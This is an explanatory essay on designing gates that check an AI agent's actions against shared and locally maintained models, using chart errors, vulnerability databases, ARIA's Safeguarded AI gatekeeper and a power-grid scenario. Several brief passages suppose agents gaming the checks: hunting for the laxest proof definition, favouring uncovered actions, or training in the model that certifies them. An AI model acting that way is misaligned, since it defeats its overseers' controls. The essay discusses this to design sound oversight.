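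A single model has no boundaries between owners, but it can have boundaries between the parts that different teams write. At either kind of boundary, the people responsible can find overlaps and gaps by comparing the declared scopes before any command arrives, as IC-ENC does with charts.

### One reef in two places

On 17 January 2013, the minesweeper USS *Guardian* ran aground on Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines. The crew had relied on a digital coastal chart from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) that placed the reef 7.7 nautical miles (about 14 kilometres) from its true position.

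Chartier (2013), in *Digital Nautical Chart (DNC) Discrepancies, Immediate Actions and Way Ahead*, gives the agency's account of the error. In 2009, the agency used a satellite image with faulty location data and did not compare the result with its other charts. In 2011, it obtained survey data showing the correct position. Breaking Defense's *Untold Tale Behind USS Guardian Reef Grounding* (2013) reports that the agency then corrected two of the three charts with the error but missed the coastal one. As a result, charts from a single maintainer showed the same reef in two places for more than a year.

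The crew also had access to the correct charts. Navy investigators, quoted by Breaking Defense, attributed the grounding to "the failure to reconcile the known difference" between the general and coastal charts. They also blamed the crew's seamanship. In U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation Results Released* (2013), the fleet's commander says the watch team disregarded visual cues, electronic cues and alarms in the hours before the grounding. The Navy relieved the captain and three others of their duties. The crew escaped without significant injuries, but the Navy had to dismantle the ship.

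Models can become outdated under either arrangement. A central maintainer may learn of a local change late, and a local maintainer's neighbours may keep using old copies of its model. Central control did not prevent the problem in the *Guardian* case, which involved one maintainer and several copies. The agency's planned remedies included a "one feature one time" database, apparently so that a single correction would reach every chart.

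Comparing copies is one way to notice a stale model. After the grounding, the agency and its partners reviewed all 3,731 sections of its digital charts in about a week. They found errors that mattered for navigation in seven sections, one in the Sulu Sea and six off Chile. The agency could have made such comparisons before the accident, and it lists the lack of them among the root causes.

Comparing a model with the world is better still, since all the copies may be out of date. Zou argues that a system in use must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its validation still hold. For the grid, each line rating could carry the date somebody last confirmed it, and the model could abstain if that date was too old.

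### A shoal that the display leaves out

A system can also miss a fact that is in its data. The Nautical Institute's *Shoal Areas on ENCs* reproduces a warning that chart displays may omit some isolated shoals in their simpler modes, and that alarms for these shoals may not sound. It advises mariners to display all the data and inspect the route themselves rather than rely solely on the automatic check.

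Learned models can lose rare cases during training. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each report ten power cuts, and the backup generator never starts at one hospital but always starts at the others. A model that always predicts a successful start is right 99.9% of the time but always wrong about that one hospital. Single and merged models are the most prone to this. In Hou's tests of FedWorld, naive pooling overwrote correct local rules.

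An average score hides such a failure, so testers have to look at each site separately. Even then, a site may have too few cases to reveal it. For example, a generator that fails half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of starting three times in a row. Local staff may know about the fault sooner, so they need a way to report an exception that overrides the general prediction.

### How a model can tell that it should abstain

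A learned model may have no declared scope to check a question against, but its developers can measure how far a new question lies from the training examples and make the model abstain beyond a set distance. The measure has to account for combinations of conditions. For example, the training records may include many hot afternoons and many outages of line 40, but no outage of line 40 on a hot afternoon.

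Developers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points. The copies' predictions tend to agree where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a reason to abstain. Agreement is less informative because the copies can share an error. After an action takes effect, operators can compare the prediction with meter readings and suspend the model if its errors grow.

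None of these methods reliably reveals a missing variable. A routine command to open line 12 resembles thousands of earlier commands, and the predicted flows will match the meters whether or not the hospital's generator works. The model therefore cannot detect that some of the command's effects are outside its scope. Someone has to list the hospital beforehand as one of the parties the command affects.

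Suppose 5% of questions are out of scope, and a detector flags 90% of them and 2% of the rest. It flags 6.4% of all questions. It misses another 0.5%, or one question in 200, which are out of scope but get an ordinary answer.

Those unflagged answers are the most dangerous, because the gate cannot distinguish them from sound ones. If the model abstains, the gate can still try something else. Suppose a false pass is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask a person, and the person would catch the harm. The gate should then ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%. If the real chance is 5% but a model outside its scope confidently estimates 0.01%, the gate will pass the action without asking. The *Guardian*'s crew would probably have been safer with a coastal chart that was blank around the reef, because a blank area is a reason to slow down, consult another chart or go around.

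### Refuse, pass, ask or use a cautious bound

Refusing every uncovered question is the simplest rule, but refusals add up over a long task. If 5% of questions fall outside every scope, a task of 20 independent steps, with one question each, finishes without interruption only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For 90% of such tasks to finish, the uncovered share would have to be about 0.5%. In practice, gaps tend to cluster. If they all fell within one task in 20, the other 95% of tasks would finish, so the number of interrupted tasks depends on where the gaps are as well as how many there are.

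Letting actions through when no model covers them avoids the interruptions, but an agent that searches for plans that use few resources would then choose such actions more often, and the uncovered share of questions would rise above 5%. Letting them through is reasonable only for actions that people can easily undo and that cannot do much damage in the meantime, such as taking an extra measurement.

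A cautious bound is a crude rule that needs few facts and errs towards blocking. For example, if a line has no recorded rating, the gate could assume the lowest rating of any line at that voltage, which would still let small changes pass. A bound can also limit where a refusal applies. Within days of the grounding, the NGA issued a warning that marked out the unsafe area of its coastal chart, so ships could keep using the rest.

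Asking a person brings in knowledge that no model contains, but it takes time. To compare this with using the bound, suppose AI agents carry out 1,000 tasks of 20 steps each day. This leaves about 1,000 questions that no model covers, of which we assume ten concern harmful actions. A person needs three minutes per question, stops 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones. The bound stops all the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones.

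| Rule for uncovered questions | Harmful actions allowed per day | Harmless actions stopped per day | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 990 | none |
| Pass | 10 | 0 | none |
| Ask a person | 1 | 20 | 50 hours |
| Use the bound | 0 | 198 | none |
| Use the bound, then ask about whatever it stops | 1 | 4 | about 10 hours |

With the bound alone, the gate rejects only about 1% of all questions, and 81% of tasks finish without interruption. Adding a person lets through most of the harmless actions that the bound would stop, but leads to one mistake a day. If that mistake could black out a city, using the bound alone is better.

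It is an assumption, though, that the bound never fails. Using a low rating for a power line protects against overloading it, but not against cutting power to a hospital whose generator is broken.

### When the people who answer fall behind

In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Hundreds of organizations assign these identifiers, and many are software makers covering their own products. MITRE, the non-profit organization that runs the program, also serves as an assigner "of last resort". Its *Contacting the CVE Program* offers a form for requesting an identifier when no other assigner covers the product.

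The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details centrally, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs this database and once aimed to analyse every flaw. NIST fell behind in early 2024 and has never cleared the backlog. An inspector general's review put the backlog at 27,000 flaws, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Inspector General*.

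NIST (2026) says its staff analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But annual submissions had risen by 263% since 2020, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

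In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that meet certain criteria, such as those that attackers are known to be exploiting. It lists the rest without immediate analysis, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular flaw. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the assigner has already supplied one. This avoids duplicate work but removes a second opinion on scores that often come from the maker of the flawed product.

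A marked gap is better than a hidden one, but only if the software that reads the database handles it correctly. Many scanners find vulnerable programs by matching them against the product identifiers in the database. If a record has no identifier, a scanner may report nothing, and its user may assume the program is safe. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) quotes Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, as saying that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records lack a machine-readable identifier.

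The program that issues the identifiers nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned that its government contract would run out the next day, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the program, extended it at the last minute. Much of the work was distributed among hundreds of assigners, but they depended on that one contract, so the program still had a single point of failure.

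Two European alternatives appeared that spring. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which an EU directive had already required. The database gives flaws its own identifiers and links them to CVE numbers. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, in which participating organizations assign identifiers without first getting a block of numbers from a central body. Either could help if the American program stopped, but more numbering systems also create more chances to miss that two identifiers refer to the same flaw.

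By late 2026, the American CVE program was still running, and CISA had published a plan to improve the quality of its records. The number of new CVEs remains a problem, partly because AI helps researchers find flaws faster. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 for the year. If NIST analysed as many as it did in 2025, it would cover fewer than half.

In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to write CISA's authority over the program into law. Officials replied that rigid rules could make the program less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

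A gate that decides whether an AI agent may install a program could consult databases like these, but it would need separate rules for a program with no recorded flaws, a program with a flaw that nobody has analysed, and a database that does not respond. If it treated a missing severity score as a low one, it could wrongly approve any program with a dangerous flaw that NIST had set aside.

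## Shared rules with locally kept models

The CVE program uses one format for identifying software vulnerabilities, but many software makers assign the identifiers for their own products. A system for checking AI actions could also share some parts and leave others to the people who know a particular place or machine. Eight parts need someone to maintain them: names and units, the modelling language, interfaces, the proof checker, physical laws, the current state of the world, local rules and risk thresholds.

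In most cases, a part of the system belongs at the centre if it must be identical for everyone or rarely changes, and with a local party if it changes often and that party would notice an error first. Risk thresholds are harder to place because they depend on who would suffer the harm.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build several of the shared parts. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Every guarantee would depend on the gatekeeper's mathematical models, which Dalrymple called a "root of trust", so teams of people would have to audit them. Experts in different fields would write these models in a common language,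 so that a model of an epidemic could pass the effect of a lockdown to a model of electricity demand.

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade countries to use the most powerful AI only with such guarantees. The thesis argues that such an agreement could be stable if the work took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time.

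The plan changed in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research on the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking models. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, partly because it no longer expected dangerous AI models to stay unavailable to the public.

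Nora Ammann, the new director, set out the revised plan in May 2026 in a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann attributes the £18 million shift to the pace of AI progress. The plan's aim also changed, towards making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Without such an agreement, nobody has to adopt the common parts, so grid operators and AI companies will use them only if they find them worthwhile. The change of aim also postpones any test of a gatekeeper on a power grid.

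### Names, languages and interfaces

Names and units have to mean the same thing to everyone. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after one team's software reported thruster impulses in pound-force seconds and another team's software read them as newton-seconds, which are about 4.45 times smaller. A central registry can prevent such mistakes, but it would become a bottleneck if it had to approve the name of every new switch. It could instead give each region a prefix and let the region name its own equipment, much as the owner of an internet domain can create addresses within it.

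The modelling language is harder to standardize. Differential equations suit voltages that change continuously, while Petri nets, which are diagrams of steps that wait for one another, suit a repair crew's procedure. Requiring a single language would exclude whatever it describes badly, but if everyone chose their own, no program could combine the models. Ammann wants a common substrate on which people can define and combine many languages. The thesis compares this substrate to the relational model of 1970, which let different databases share one query language, SQL.

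AI can help write the rules for such models without being able to enforce or ignore them. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, a 2026 essay from the programme, demonstrates this with airline records. Each flight coupon belongs to a one-way journey, and each journey belongs to a ticket. The coupon also lists a ticket number, which should match the journey's ticket. A language model can propose rules like this one, and an ordinary program tests them against the data. Many of the proposed rules passed, but some failed.

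A similar rule for grids would be that no operator's limit on a line's current may exceed the level at which either end disconnects automatically. One operator might raise its limit to 2,550 amperes while its neighbour sets the disconnection point at 2,100. The edits are in different files, so software that compares only text would merge them without an error. Under Ammann's plan, the merge would fail with an error identifying the broken rule, provided someone had already written that rule.

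The two parties at an interface should write its terms together, using a shared template. A central office writing the terms would not know when a protection setting changed. If each side wrote its own description, the two descriptions could contradict each other, as they did before the European grid failure of 2006.

### A proof that anyone can check

The proof checker decides whether a certificate proves the claim it is meant to support. A certificate is evidence that is much easier to check than to find. For example, discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some work, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

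For systems that change over time, a certificate can be a Lyapunov function, a quantity that provably shrinks at every step. In the earlier example of two tanks, a step of 0.1 multiplies the difference in volume, d, by 0.8, so d² falls to 0.64 of its previous value each time. This proves, without a simulation, that the levels even out from any starting point. With a step of 1.2, d² grows by a factor of 1.96 each time, and the proof fails. AI could search for such functions in systems too complicated to analyse by hand. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small program can check the result.

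AI has already made some proofs much quicker to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. But a program's code largely determines what the program does, whereas a proof about a power grid also depends on line ratings and other facts that may be wrong.

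All parties should use the same definition of a valid proof, and each should run its own copy of the checker. If regions wrote their own definitions, an agent could look for the laxest one. If only one central server ran the checker, its failure would stop every region. A bug in the shared checker could let a false proof pass everywhere, so two teams should each write a checker from the same definition, and a proof should have to pass both.

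Organizations also need a way to trust each other's certificates, which Ammann treats as an open problem. A certificate for last month's version of a network is weak evidence about today's. Each certificate could include a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes whenever the file does, but this would identify the file without showing that it describes the real line. Some owners will also refuse to reveal their models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might help, but they need more work before they can handle models this large.

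### Physical laws, live facts and local exceptions

One central team should maintain the equations for power flow. If each region simplified them in its own way, a plan could pass on one side of a border and fail on the other for no physical reason. The team should compare measurements from all regions to catch mistakes in the equations. If loads are 5% above the predictions in most regions, the equations are probably wrong, but if only one region has the problem, its line data is the first thing to check.

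The owner of each piece of equipment should report its current state, with a time and an expiry date. Under Ammann's plan, every AI agent has its own copy of the model, and the copies exchange updates in the background. This lets agents work in parallel, but their copies may differ for a while. One agent could approve the outage of line 12 at the same moment as an agent in a neighbouring region approves the outage of line 40, because neither copy yet includes the other outage.

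The regions could prevent this by dividing the spare capacity in advance. Suppose the third line, which both outages affect, runs at 75% of its rating, and each outage would add 15 percentage points. The operator holds 15 of the 25 spare points and its neighbour holds 10. The operator's agent can open line 12 without asking, but the neighbour's agent must borrow five points before it opens line 40. Actions that fit within a region's share stay fast because they need no message across the border.

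Local rules record exceptions, such as a hospital generator that staff have to start by hand. A central editor might delete such a rule as an outlier, so the people who know about the exception should maintain the rule. A region should be able to tighten a rule immediately but should wait for review before loosening one. A region could abuse the power to tighten rules, for example by understating the capacity of its power lines to keep out a competitor's electricity. Restrictions that affect neighbours should therefore expire after, say, two days unless the region supplies evidence for them.

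### Who sets the acceptable risk

As an example of a safety specification, the first thesis gives a limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Such a limit can block an action that lowers the overall risk. Suppose that leaving a sagging line switched on carries a 10% chance that a fire injures someone, and that switching it off carries a 1% chance of harming a hospital patient whom the fire would not have reached. A limit of 0.5% would stop the AI from switching the line off, even though doing so cuts the overall risk from 10% to 1%. Modellers can calculate these figures, but the people at risk should have a say in which rule applies. ARIA has funded six teams, with backgrounds that include economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect society's values.

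A region could set its own limit for harm that stays within its borders, but harm that crosses them needs a common limit. If each of 50 regions accepted a 0.1% annual chance of starting a continent-wide blackout, the chance of at least one would be nearly 5% a year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). To keep the total at 0.1%, each region could accept only about 0.002%. Regions could be stricter than the common limit but not looser, much as the Basel output floor restricts how far banks' own models can lower their capital requirements.

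### What exists so far

People can already use one product of this work, CatColab, a web tool from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation. Users choose a "logic", a restricted language for one kind of model, and use it to build models that a computer can analyse. Since the June release of Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users of every logic have been able to combine models by declaring a variable that the models share. In one example, a model of rabbits eating grass and a model of foxes eating rabbits combine into one food chain because both include the rabbits.

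That covers models written in the same logic. Topos Institute promised translation between logics "soon" in *Introducing CatColab* (2024), but its general description of the tool, *CatColab*, leaves combining models in different logics to future versions. Combining a network model with a repair schedule would probably require this. Advanced simulation is also still to come. The June release connected CatColab to more powerful simulation software only as a proof of concept, and in July Cuffaro was still working on a fuller connection (*More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, 2026).

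CatColab now keeps a time-stamped history of edits. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) had set the higher goal of recording who makes each assumption and why they think it holds. An investigator would need those reasons after an accident, since the time of an edit doesn't show whether an engineer measured a rating or guessed it.

Ink & Switch, a research lab, is building a platform called GAIOS to connect the programme's modelling tools. When Ink & Switch published *Introducing GAIOS* in November 2025, the platform could already control who had access to a document, but its developers were still working on how to handle edits that someone backdates after losing permission. When everyone has a local copy, a dismissed engineer could otherwise add a false rating that appears to predate the dismissal.

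The common substrate remains a plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes a single definition of the programme's languages as an "intended output". The goals in Ammann's thesis include merging that detects broken rules, fast local copies for many agents, and certificates that organizations can exchange.

### Paying for the shared parts and changing them

ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for the platform and its user interfaces, on contracts of 27 to 30 months. The whole programme ends in late 2027, but grid operators would need the tools for decades. Ammann lists the upkeep of the open-source tools, including their documentation, standards and governance, among the unresolved questions.

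Maintaining the shared rules need not be expensive. Ten engineers at £150,000 a year each would cost 50 grid operators £30,000 a year each. But each operator would benefit even if only the others paid, and a single sponsor could withdraw its funding, as nearly happened to the CVE program. Regulators could make a fee compulsory, but it should not depend on how many actions pass the check, because the maintainer would then earn more by making the check lenient.

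Permission to change a part should also depend on the part. One possible division is:

| Part | Who approves a change | What a local party can do immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Names and units | central registry | add names under its own prefix |
| Modelling language | standards group | define a new language on the common substrate |
| Interfaces | the parties on both sides | reduce what it guarantees, with notice |
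| Proof checker | standards group, after rechecking old certificates | refuse a certificate it cannot confirm |
| Physical laws | central technical team | add a safety margin |
| Current state | owner of the equipment | update it |
| Local rules | the region, with review of looser rules | make a rule stricter |
| Risk thresholds | regulator, after consulting those at risk | set a stricter limit |

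In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. Ostrom found that in long-lasting arrangements, most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and people could settle disputes cheaply. In larger systems, small groups managed their own part within layers of bigger organizations. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) analysed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found these principles well supported.

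One of Ostrom's cases suggests how a local party could contest a shared rule. Farmers around Valencia, Spain, have shared irrigation canals for centuries. The farmers on each canal elect an official, and the officials meet every week as a court. The official from the canal in dispute steps aside, and the others decide the case under that canal's rules. If a regional engineer contested a shared equation, engineers from other regions could likewise judge the evidence without the team that maintains the equation.

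While a challenge is pending, the gate should usually apply the stricter version. Even if only one challenge in 20 is right, this policy is better if acting on a real error would do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless restriction.

Ostrom's findings have limits here. The cases in the book each involved between 50 and 15,000 people in one country, and Ostrom excluded cases where users could do major harm to outsiders. A bad switching decision harms patients and households outside any group of grid operators, so they need representatives or a regulator who can vote on risk thresholds and bring challenges. A lenient line rating is also harder to spot than a neighbouring farmer taking too much water.

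### When a certified action does harm

Zhang and colleagues, in their July 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), warn that a flaw in a world model carries over, without being noticed, into every certification that relies on it. If a model understates how easily cars skid in the rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well when tested in the same model. A mixed design has this weakness wherever many regions share an equation or a learned model. Agents should therefore not train in the model used to check them, and certification should include real-world tests.

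Keeping a model locally may also give an organization less control than it expects. World models need records that pair actions with their results, such as the logs of a fleet of robots, and developers can't collect these from the web. Zhang and colleagues expect that this could concentrate control in a few firms. Fifty utilities could each keep their own model and still depend on the one supplier that trained all fifty. A public agency that buys an automated system may likewise have to test it in the vendor's simulator, and may be unable to tell whether the system is robust or only does well under conditions the vendor selected.

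The brief recommends creating public pools of action records, using evaluators who are independent of both the developer and whoever would otherwise define the test conditions, and giving public agencies access to the simulations they rely on. It also divides the work between central and local bodies. In the United States, the National Science Foundation would coordinate shared data and simulators, NIST would develop common evaluation methods, and agencies for each sector would define the operating conditions and what to report. The institute discloses funding from Nvidia and Google, and one co-author heads a company that develops world models. Such companies could benefit from publicly funded data, though the proposed independent testing would also constrain them.

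To establish who is responsible for an accident, Zhang and colleagues want AI systems that act in the physical world to keep a timed record of their sensor readings, their interpretation of those readings and their resulting actions. If the hospital lost power after a certified command, investigators could use such a record to distinguish several cases:

- The operator supplied a wrong line rating. The operator should answer for it.
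- A shared equation was wrong. Responsibility should fall on its maintainer or on the company that sold a product containing it.
- The agent acted outside the conditions that the certificate covered. The organization that deployed it should answer.
- Everything worked as intended, and the accident was part of the risk that the threshold allowed. Nobody made a mistake, so compensation would have to come from insurance or a common fund.

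The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for defects in that software. If volunteers maintained the proof checker, the companies that sell gates containing it would face the claims, so they would have a reason to help pay for its upkeep.

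Courts could accept a certificate as evidence of reasonable care until its holder learns of a relevant error. Operators would have little reason to pay for a certificate that gave them no protection. The protection should not be complete, though, because an operator who later discovered a wrong rating would have less reason to report it.

### Line 12 under a mixed design

At noon, the agent proposes to open line 12 at two o'clock so the repair crew can work on it. The gate looks up the line's name in the shared directory, which lists the regional operator, its neighbour, the repair contractor and the hospital. Each party runs its own model and returns the results in common units.

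The operator predicts that the most heavily affected neighbouring line will reach 92% of its rating and that 80 megawatts will cross the border, within the neighbour's limit of 100. The contractor confirms that nobody will touch line 12 until the operator reports it dead. The operator also puts the chance that the hospital's supply fails during the work at 0.08%. The shared limit for a ward losing power is 0.1%, but the hospital has set its own limit of 0.05%. Its backup generator, which fails one time in 20, would reduce the risk to 0.004%, but it is under repair until four, so the gate blocks the command.

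The agent then tries four o'clock. The hospital's model now passes the plan, but line 40 is out until five o'clock, and the operator has lent its neighbour 5 points of spare capacity on the third line for the outage. Opening line 12 needs 15 points and the operator has only 10 left, so the gate blocks the command again.

Opening line 12 at five o'clock passes every test. The agent assembles a certificate with a fingerprint of each party's model and current data, and the operator and its neighbour confirm it with their own copies of the proof checker. At ten to five, the hospital reports that the generator repair is running late. This changes the hospital's data, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate holds the command. The generator passes a test at twenty to six. The agent repeats the check, and line 12 opens at six.

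The meter on the neighbouring line then reads 94% instead of the predicted 92%. The operator sends the difference to the central team, which compares it with reports from other regions before deciding whether to review the equations.

The hospital's status report expires every hour, so the gate would still have held the command at five if the staff had forgotten to mention the delay. The gate would have opened the line with no working generator only if somebody had confirmed the generator was ready without checking it.
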